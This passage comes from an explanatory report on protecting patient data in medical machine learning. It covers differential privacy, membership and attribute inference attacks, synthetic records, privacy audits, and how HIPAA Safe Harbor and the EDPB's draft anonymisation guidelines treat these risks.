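The inequality must also hold with S and S′ swapped. Researchers call ε (epsilon) the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, a result that has a 10% chance of appearing without the woman's data has between a 3.7% and a 27% chance of appearing with it.

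Most medical studies achieve differential privacy by adding noise during training, using DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training takes a small batch of records, calculates how each one would change the model to reduce its error, and applies the average change. DP-SGD first shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and an unusual patient's record would produce a change of 12, DP-SGD scales that change down to 1. It then adds random noise from a bell curve, scaled to the limit, so that nobody can easily tell whether any one record contributed. It repeats this over many steps and keeps a running total of the privacy budget used.

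### How certain an attacker can become

The definition limits how much an attacker can learn about membership from the finished model. If δ is zero, Bayes' rule gives:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that the woman's record was in the training data. The table also shows the limit for an insurer who knows that 20 of its 10,000 applicants were in the data.

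| ε | Starting from even odds | Starting from 20 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 86% |

At an ε of 8, which is typical of medical studies, the limit seems to promise almost nothing. But ε describes only the most revealing results that the noise could produce, and most results reveal far less. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, get tighter limits by using the whole range of results. They start from a curve, f. If an attack wrongly flags a share α of the people who were not in the data, f(α) is the smallest share of real members that it must miss. They then prove that:

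chance that an attack succeeds ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the attacker's chance of success without seeing the model. The same formula applies to guessing a withheld attribute, reconstructing a record, and singling a person out, which is a necessary step toward re-identification. It holds even against an attacker who has every record in the dataset except one.

For example, if ε is 1 and δ is zero, an attack that would succeed 1% of the time without the model can succeed at most 2.7% of the time with it. The benefit of using the full curve is clearest when ε is larger. If a single result is released with Gaussian noise set to give an ε of 8 at a δ of one in 100,000, an attacker who starts from even odds about whether a record was in the data can be right at most about 80% of the time. The limit calculated from ε alone would be 99.97%. The 80% figure is an average, and in about 3% of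 the cases where the record was in the data, the attacker could still become 99% certain that it was.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level results of the 2020 US Census, which had an ε of 10.6. A standard calculation puts the most an attacker could gain over guessing at more than 99 percentage points. An earlier refinement lowers that limit to 73 points, and their method lowers it to 52. Because the risk is lower than older formulas suggest, a hospital could add about 20% less noise for the same protection. In one text-classification task, reducing the noise this way raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

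The choice of baseline can also make a release look safer than it is. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, anyone who guesses "healthy" every time is right 99.99% of the time, so even a perfect attack could improve on that by only 0.01 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that the Census release would improve an attacker's guesses about such a disease by less than 0.001 points. They warn that an organization could exploit this by picking a convenient baseline.

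### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits only how much more can be learned about a person because their data were included. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) give the example of a study that links smoking to heart disease. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can then infer that his risk is higher, whether or not he took part in the study.

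The same is true of the probes for sex and race. If blood tests differ between men and women across the population, a model trained with an ε of 1 can still learn the difference, because it doesn't depend on any single patient. The model's hidden layers may then reveal the sex of a patient who was never in the training data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) reports that private training with an ε of 1 did little to prevent attribute inference. This is consistent with Kulynych and colleagues' formula, because the formula limits only the gain over a baseline, and their attacker can already learn population patterns from everyone else's records.

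The noise added during differentially private training does not protect records that a hospital later feeds into the model. If the hospital computes an embedding of a new brain scan and shares it, an attacker may match it to another scan of the same person, even if the hospital trained the encoder with strong differential privacy.

The guarantee also depends on whether it applies to each record or each patient. DP-SGD usually limits the effect of each record. If a patient has three X-rays, each protected with an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the guarantee for the patient weakens to an ε of 3, which raises the limit on an attacker's certainty from 73% to 95%. Patients commonly have several images. Askari and Golnari's sample of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public X-ray dataset, had 44,622 images, about three each. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe synthetic financial documents, made with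 a claimed ε of 8, that contained real names and phone numbers, possibly because those details appeared in many of the original documents.

### The cost in accuracy

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models often remained clinically useful at ε near 10 but lost substantial accuracy near 1, especially with small or varied datasets. In one study of chest X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 at ε = 7.9 and to 0.84 at ε = 0.5. In a study of tabular data, it fell from about 0.98 to 0.92 at ε = 10 and to 0.70 at ε = 1.

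How much performance a model loses in differentially private training depends heavily on its pretraining. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect five findings in 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The table gives average AUCs by type of pretraining. The last column gives the lowest AUC for any sex or age band, usually that of patients aged 70 or over.

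| Earlier training | Without privacy | ε of 1 or less | Worst group, ε of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Everyday images with labels | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Everyday images without labels | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| Chest X-rays, with private training | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

A model that can already read X-rays has less to learn from the noisy updates, so it loses less performance. But the X-rays used in its earlier training also came from patients, and the privacy guarantee in the fourth row doesn't cover those patients. Protecting them too, as in the fifth row, reduced performance by another 0.05. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues roughly halved the loss for the fourth model on two datasets by training only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the total noise.

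Differential privacy lowered the AUC of the worst group by 0.059 in the fourth row, slightly more than the average loss of 0.051. The groups compared were large, consisting of men, women and broad age bands. Patients with rare conditions should lose more, because DP-SGD shrinks the largest changes to the model, which their records call for, and there are too few of these records to average out the noise. Knolle and colleagues cite research suggesting that models need to memorize some unusual cases to predict such cases well, so preventing memorization would be expected to reduce accuracy for those patients. Direct evidence from medicine is limited. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that compared the effects on different groups, and *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that accuracy can fall faster for less common classes.

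The choice of accuracy measure also matters. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports that private training lowered the AUC for predicting death only from 0.898 to 0.896, but warns that a single measure can hide the loss in performance. Training also took four times as long. Tasks with many possible answers appear to lose more accuracy. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), the best private model for assigning diagnosis codes had an F1 score of 0.33 at an ε of 6, compared with 0.52 without privacy. F1 combines the share of correct codes that the model finds with the share of its assigned codes that are correct.

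### Synthetic records

A hospital could instead train a generator on real patients' records and release only the synthetic records it produces. No synthetic record belongs to a real person, but a generator that has memorized a patient's record may produce a near copy of it.

In *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and concluded that privacy remains the main problem. Long passages copied from real notes may include an unusual combination of treatments. A rare phrase such as "the accident was widely reported in the press" could lead an attacker to a newspaper story. The reviewers recommend redacting the real notes before training the generator.

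Zhumagambetov and colleagues trained four generators of synthetic intensive-care data on up to 21,057 stays from 16,320 patients in MIMIC-IV, using nine variables such as heart rate, sodium and the SOFA score. They then tried eight membership attacks. Most of these checked whether a real stay was suspiciously close to the synthetic ones, and some used other real stays to judge what distance to expect.

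When generators were trained on about 100 stays, several attacks did better than guessing, and the Diffusion-TS generator was especially vulnerable. With more than 500 stays, every attack had an AUC of about 0.5, equivalent to guessing. Attackers did not need other data from the same hospital, because comparison stays from eICU worked about as well. Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic records from generators trained on more than 500 stays "can be regarded as anonymous" under conditions that a hospital can check.

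The researchers' own control experiment weakens that conclusion. They gave the attacks the real training records in place of synthetic ones, which is the worst possible leak. Two of the eight attacks still performed poorly on the time series, and a third fell to chance when there were 16,000 stays, so the failure of these three on synthetic data is not evidence that the data are safe. The other five recognized the real records, so their failure on synthetic data is stronger evidence of safety, but an average AUC of 0.5 could still hide a few patients whose records the generator had copied.

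The researchers also did not test an attacker who obtains the generator itself, or one who tries to infer attributes. They argue that resistance to membership inference makes attribute inference harmless, because the attacker would first need to know that the target was in the training data. This overlooks patterns that hold across the population. An attacker could train a probe for sex on synthetic records that include it, then use the probe on another hospital's real measurements. Synthetic data that is useful for studying differences between men and women will also support this attack.

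Differential privacy is hardest to add to a generator when the training set is small, which is also when it would help most. *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (2026) describes a private generator that was unstable with 120 training patients, about the size at which ordinary generators leaked. The shortage of data especially harmed small groups.

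### Testing before release

A hospital can run tests that no outsider can, because it knows who its patients are and has several records for many of them. Before sharing embeddings of brain scans, it can take patients who were scanned on two visits, treat one scan as the attacker's copy, and search for the other among the scans of all its patients. It should leave out pairs of scans from the same visit, which make matching too easy, and include pairs from different machines. Before sharing a model, it can train many versions with and without each patient's records.

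The result of a memorization test depends on which records are tested. Knolle and colleagues found that their random forest had detectably memorized 94% of its training records, but they detected memorization in only about 2% of patients' later emergency records. Testing only later records would miss most of the memorization, but testing only the training records would not show what an attacker could do with a different record of the same person.

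Scores for individual patients matter because two models with the same average score can expose very different numbers of people. Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers for each of several designs and calculated an attack AUC for every patient. These are their CheXpert results for two encoders, each with a linear classifier and with a small neural network.

| Encoder and classifier | AUC for diagnosis | Average attack AUC | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
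|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The two middle designs have almost the same average, but one exposes twice as many patients. The test also suggests that replacing RAD-DINO's neural network classifier with a linear one would be an easy improvement, because the linear classifier was slightly better at diagnosis and far less revealing. However, Askari and Golnari tested only the classifiers, so they could not tell what the RAD-DINO encoder had memorized from the CheXpert images in its own training data.

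Hospitals also need separate results for different patient groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that models consistently leaked more about minority groups than about others. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) proposes attacking records chosen from a particular group, because an attack on randomly chosen records may understate the harm to unusual ones.

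Tests with the same name may measure different things. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, compared the published tests of four hospital-record generators. All four reported membership inference, but one test ignored the order of events in a patient's history, and another labeled the closest half of the records as members. The three researchers recommend giving each patient a random label, as in the MIMIC-IV memorization audit by Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues. They found that a deliberately overtrained model recovered these labels and could also reproduce 100 entries of a training patient's record almost perfectly, given enough of the preceding history. They have not yet shown how well the labels predict copying in a normally trained model.

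Even a careful test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, attacked synthetic data based on the gene activity of cancer patients. A basic attack, which gave every gene equal weight, found 38% of the training patients while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. When they removed the strongest patterns shared across patients, the same kind of attack found 60%. Both attacks targeted the same synthetic data, so a hospital that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the risk. Tests may also underestimate the risk for hospital databases, which spread each patient's history over many linked tables. According to *Finding Connections* (2026), current attacks do not make good use of those links.

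An attack's success rate gives a minimum estimate of the risk, while differential privacy sets a maximum. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both, and judging accuracy by whether the model is still safe for its clinical task. The two figures can be far apart. With an ε of 8, an attack might do no better than guessing even though the guarantee would allow it to be right 80% of the time, and nobody would know how much of that gap a better attack could close.

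Failing a membership inference test matters less if knowing that someone was in the training data would reveal little about them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an attack is a threat only if it tells the attacker something new and is very precise. An attack with a low average score may still be precise enough to matter for a few people, so a low average should not be ignored.

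Zhumagambetov and colleagues expect the safety margin they measured to shrink as attacks improve. A hospital can test a new model against the new attacks, but it cannot recall synthetic records it has already published.

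## What the law makes of these findings and how it might change

Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to run any of these tests before it shares data. Research on models could still affect the hospital's legal position by giving it actual knowledge that the data could identify a patient, or by showing that something it releases, such as an embedding, is itself an identifier.

### What counts as actual knowledge

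HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes four situations in which a hospital would have actual knowledge:

- It knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- It gives data to one of its own researchers, knowing that a relative of the researcher is in the file and that the details would reveal which record is the relative's.
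- It releases the record of a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, knowing that the media reported the birth.
- Someone has told it that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.

According to HHS, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself mean a hospital knows that anyone would use those methods on its data. HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a research team's skills, because it meant Safe Harbor to be simple. So a hospital whose staff have read Jiang and colleagues' study of redacted notes can still release such notes.

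The law is less clear for a hospital that attacks its own data. Suppose it runs DIRI on its redacted notes and matches 9% of them to the right patients, as Morris and colleagues did. Because this result is about the hospital's own notes, a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital has concluded that the notes can identify people, which is how HHS defines actual knowledge. The hospital could reply that DIRI worked only because it had detailed patient profiles, which the recipient of the notes lacks. HHS's guidance does not settle the point, and the uncertainty gives hospitals a reason not to test their notes, since a successful attack might count as actual knowledge.

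Actual knowledge also determines how much a hospital must remove from notes beyond the listed identifiers. HHS warns that a doctor's account of a patient's history or lifestyle may readily identify the patient. An employee who reads that a patient lives on the 14th floor of a block with a broken lift might realize that this detail could identify the patient. But if software processes the notes and nobody reads them, the hospital may never gain the knowledge that would require it to delete that detail.

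### Whether an embedding is an identifier

Two items on the Safe Harbor list might cover an embedding of a brain scan: biometric identifiers, "including finger and voice prints", and the catch-all for unique identifying numbers, characteristics and codes. HHS defines an identifying characteristic as anything that "distinguishes an individual and allows for identification".

Bajar and colleagues describe brain anatomy as a biometric trait, and embeddings from one of their encoders matched over 90% of scans. HHS's treatment of codes also supports counting embeddings as identifiers. Safe Harbor generally bars codes derived from a patient's information, including the output of a hash function that has no secret key. A hash function turns an input, such as a Social Security number, into a fixed string of characters. If it has no secret key, anyone can apply it to a list of known numbers and look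 for the same string. An attacker with a public encoder can do much the same with a collection of scans. The encoder may even be more useful, because a hash matches only an identical input, while embeddings can match scans of the same patient taken years apart.

One argument against treating embeddings as biometric identifiers is that an embedding leads only to another scan, not to a name as a Social Security number does. HHS's definition requires that a characteristic allow identification as well as distinguish the person, and Pernet and colleagues found no widely available library of named brain scans. A rule that covered embeddings would probably also cover small tables of ordinary brain measurements, since those can match scans too. The Safe Harbor list includes full-face photographs but no images of internal anatomy.

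HHS's guidance does not mention embeddings. The argument against treating them as identifiers is somewhat stronger under the guidance's wording, but it depends on scans with patients' names attached being scarce and would weaken if a hospital's archive leaked.

### Inferences and trained models

The table applies Safe Harbor to the other main findings. Only the first answer is settled.

| What happens | Position under Safe Harbor |
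|---|---|
| A probe predicts sex, race or a diagnosis | No breach, because the hospital could have released the fact itself |
| A model guesses the borough or month from a fully redacted note | Probably no breach, because the note contains no listed identifier |
| An encoder that received exact dates or full ZIP codes produces an embedding | Possibly a breach, because HHS bars derivatives of listed identifiers |
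| A model repeats a patient's name and diagnosis from its training notes | Very probably a disclosure of protected information |
| An attacker learns that a clinic's model was trained on a particular person's record | Unclear |

Membership attacks are a difficult case because HHS counts the fact that a named person was treated at a certain clinic as protected health information. A successful attack on an HIV clinic's model reveals that fact, but the clinic shared only numerical weights, and the attacker supplied the name. Whether the clinic disclosed protected information may depend on whether the weights count as health information about that patient, which the guidance does not address.

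The law is simpler for a company that trains its own model on Safe Harbor records it receives, because the Privacy Rule no longer applies to those records. Jiang and colleagues think this is a mistake, and argue that models trained on de-identified or even synthetic notes need the same privacy precautions as the notes.

### What an expert can take into account

Expert determination could address many of these questions, because the expert must consider what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information. HHS suggests judging each feature by whether it stays the same over time, whether it appears in a source that includes names, and how well it distinguishes people. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of sex, birth year and three-digit ZIP code is unique for only about 0.04% of US residents.

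An expert who applied these tests without considering models could miss a risk. HHS classifies blood glucose as low-risk because it varies, but Liao and Voldman's probes recovered sex and chronic illness from series of changing measurements.

Linkage causes a different problem when a hospital releases several files. HHS describes an expert who approves one file with detailed locations and broad age groups, and another with exact ages and broad locations, after checking that nobody can merge them. If both files included brain embeddings of the same patients, a recipient might be able to merge the files by matching the embeddings, and the expert would discover this only by testing for it.

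Expert determination therefore depends on the expert's threat model, and the rule sets no minimum standard for one. HHS requires no particular degree or method, although it can review the expert's experience and written analysis. Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, report that hospitals and researchers seldom use expert determination, largely because its requirements are vague and it puts heavy pressure on the person who certifies the data.

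### The European draft guidelines

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no list of identifiers to delete. Data is anonymous if it does not relate to anyone who can be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used", and the law does not cover anonymous data. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft explanation of this standard, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that a final version would replace an opinion from 2014.

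The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the organization has to investigate further.

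Detailed hospital records would usually fail the first criterion, because several days of measurements are almost certain to be unique. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) makes the same point about detailed clinical and genomic profiles. Blood tests and brain scans differ under the second criterion. The EDPB suggests that records of a physiological state may pass if the state varies over time and many patients have similar values. Brain anatomy changes much more slowly, and Bajar and colleagues conclude that replacing scans with embeddings is not enough to anonymise them.

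For the third criterion, the EDPB excludes conclusions that anyone could draw from general knowledge or from data about the wider population. One way to check is to produce the data with and without a person's record and see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers use the same comparison to measure memorization. A model that links weight loss and a cough to tuberculosis would pass if it made the same prediction without a particular patient's record. A probe that predicts a woman's sex from her own released embedding depends on her record, because without it there would be no embedding to probe. That inference could count against the hospital if she is identifiable.

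The EDPB considers a person identified if they can be distinguished from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. Advertisers do this when they recognize a visitor by the settings of a web browser. Matching two nameless records could therefore have legal consequences in Europe that it would not have under Safe Harbor.

The EDPB also looks beyond average risk. An attack can succeed even if it works on only one person, and a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. The few patients whom Knolle and colleagues found to be almost fully exposed would therefore matter. But the attacker must be confident enough in the result to act on it. In the EDPB's example, correctly inferring one employee's salary without being able to tell whose it is does not violate the criterion. Jiang and colleagues' attack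 might fall short for the same reason.

Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. Redacted notes might be anonymous for a university that has no list of the patients, but not for an insurer that has their billing records. An expert can draw the same distinction under HIPAA's Expert Determination method. Under Safe Harbor, the recipient mostly doesn't matter unless the hospital actually knows that the recipient could identify patients.

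### Agreements and bans

The agreements that researchers sign to use MIMIC-IV and eICU add a protection that HIPAA does not require under either de-identification method, and they make clear who has the data. But they bind only the people who sign them, so they do not cover someone who steals a copy. The databases' managers may also never find out about an attack that a researcher carries out in private.

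The EDPB gives contracts limited weight for similar reasons, noting that the parties can revise or ignore them, but it accepts them as a supplement to technical protections. A legal ban counts for more because the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law. That assumption fails if there is evidence that nobody enforces the ban, that breaking it is worth the risk, or that people have already broken it in similar circumstances.

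Under US federal law, if a hospital or insurer identifies a patient in de-identified data it holds, the record becomes protected again, but a technology company that buys the same data is usually outside the Privacy Rule. The 1996 bill that Krzyzanowski and Manson quote set penalties of up to $250,000 and ten years in prison for misusing identifiable health information for commercial gain, but only for people who violated its provisions. It is doubtful whether a buyer who works out a patient's name from lawfully purchased data violates them.

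Some other laws address re-identification directly. Section 1798.148 of California's Civil Code prohibits it for de-identified patient data, with exceptions that include authorized tests of the de-identification. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify data without the consent of the organization that de-identified it. Without an exception for testing, a ban could stop researchers from finding weaknesses while doing little to deter criminals.

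### How costs and penalties change an attacker's choice

Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, modeled data sharing as a game with two moves. A publisher first decides how much detail to release about each person. An attacker then sees the record and tries to identify the person only if:

L × π > c

The researchers set L, the attacker's gain from a success, at $300, based on fines for breaches of health data. They set c, the cost of an attempt, at $4, roughly the price of a report from an online data broker. They took π, the chance of success, to be 1 divided by the number of people who match the record. With these figures, an attack is worthwhile only if fewer than 75 people match.

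They tried the model on 32,561 census records, to which they added ZIP codes from Tennessee. One record described a 48-year-old Asian woman in ZIP code 38363. Safe Harbor would release her age, race, sex and the ZIP prefix 383, a combination only seven people shared, and the attacker's expected profit would be about $39. The model's best policy for the publisher was to release her age and full ZIP code but withhold her race and sex. Safe Harbor forbids releasing the full ZIP code, but this policy left 96 possible people, too many to be worth an attack.

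The table compares four policies across all the records.

| Policy | Records worth attacking | Expected identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 873 | 58 |
| At least as strict as Safe Harbor, adjusted for each record | 295 | 9 |
| Greatest benefit to the publisher | 7,122 | 359 |
| No record worth attacking | 0 | 0 |

The policy that left no record worth attacking also gave the publisher over a third more value than Safe Harbor, because it kept more detail in records that matched many people. The researchers valued each full record at about $1,200, based on the research funding behind a genetic database. These results show that a fixed list like Safe Harbor's can remove too much from some records and too little from others, but they cover only age, race, sex and ZIP code, not notes, scans or a model's inferences.

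In the model, L is both the publisher's fine and the attacker's gain, so a larger fine on hospitals would make attacks more attractive. A penalty on the attacker belongs on the other side of the inequality. If q is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty, an attack is worthwhile only if:

L × π > c + q × F

For the woman in Tennessee, a $10,000 penalty would remove the profit if the attacker had a 0.4% chance of being caught. But if her identity were worth $100,000 to a blackmailer, the expected gain would be about $14,000, so the same penalty would not deter the blackmailer even if getting caught were certain. A ban is therefore likely to work better against companies that would profit a little from each of many records than against someone with a valuable target.

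Lower costs can make an attack profitable. At $4 per attempt, Jiang and colleagues' success rate of 0.34% would bring in about $1 per note, so the attack would lose money. If AI agents cut the cost to 10 cents, it would make money, provided the attacker already had the patient list. The limit on group size would rise from 75 people to 3,000. The EDPB expects AI, and agents in particular, to make attacks cheaper and to speed up the gathering of scattered public information. The price of data also varies by place. HHS noted in 2012 that the voter register was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin.

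The model assumes that attackers want money, but a jealous former partner or a curious colleague may not. The EDPB warns against relying on an apparent lack of motive, which is hard to judge and may change.

### Proposals for stricter rules

Jiang and colleagues want to replace the choice between "identified" and "de-identified" with controls that depend on the risk. Researchers who want high-risk data would go through stricter vetting, and trusted outsiders would regularly audit and renew their access. Datasets would carry digital watermarks so investigators could trace leaked copies. Hospitals would tell patients when and how others use their data, and that de-identification reduces risk without eliminating it. Before sharing data, a hospital would also estimate the data's scientific value and withhold any that was not useful enough to justify the risk.

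Graded access would do the most to prevent the attacks in the study, because it would keep notes away from recipients who hold matching patient lists. Watermarks would help only after a leak, and would not show whether someone with lawful access had identified a patient. Telling patients about the risk would correct a false impression of anonymity, but would not reduce the risk. The test of scientific value may be the hardest to apply, because researchers often find unexpected uses for a dataset.

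Bajar and colleagues propose that hospitals check how easily embeddings can be matched before releasing them. Such an audit would fit well into expert determination. Before audits could work under Safe Harbor, HHS would need to clarify whether a bad result gives a hospital actual knowledge.

*HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*, a Straight Arrow News article, quotes Lavender Jiang as saying that HIPAA "needs urgent updates". It also reports that AI singled out a real patient from a note about a pregnant woman who rode horses, but the woman was an invented example in the study.

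Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) highlights HHS's planned changes to the Privacy Rule that would give patients faster access to their records and make it easier to share information for their care, but none that concern de-identification. According to Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), HHS proposed in a separate rule to drop a requirement for "model cards", which disclose information about the AI tools in certified health software. Jiang and colleagues favor more disclosure of this general kind, through labels that state a dataset's privacy limits.

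The Justice Department treats de-identified data more strictly for reasons of national security. Its rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, restricts transfers of health data on more than 10,000 Americans to China, Russia and four other countries, even if the data has been de-identified.

### The case for keeping Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor is cheap, and a small clinic can follow it without hiring a statistician. If every release needed an expert, some clinics would probably stop sharing data, and research would rely more on large hospitals and their patients. Wan and colleagues add that there was little evidence in 2015 of anyone attacking de-identified data except to demonstrate that it was possible. The systematic review of attacks likewise found only one on health data de-identified to a recognized standard.

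Critics reply that the rule is less clear than it looks. Krzyzanowski and Manson found researchers who applied the 20,000-person minimum to five-digit ZIP codes, although the rule permits only three-digit ones. Others were so cautious that they published only coarse maps or none, which can hide local patterns of disease. Jiang and colleagues argue that Safe Harbor survives partly because companies profit from de-identified data, which gives hospitals little incentive to adopt safer but more expensive methods. They also object that a low average risk does not protect a patient with a rare history.

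The small number of recorded attacks is reassuring mainly for tables with a few demographic facts, which most of those attacks targeted. It is much weaker evidence that notes and brain embeddings are safe, because hospitals have only recently had reason to share them in bulk. HHS could keep Safe Harbor's list of identifiers for simple tables and require an expert's analysis for notes, scans and embeddings. Small clinics could still use the list, which is cheap to apply, for most of what they share, but research that depends on notes would become slower and more expensive.
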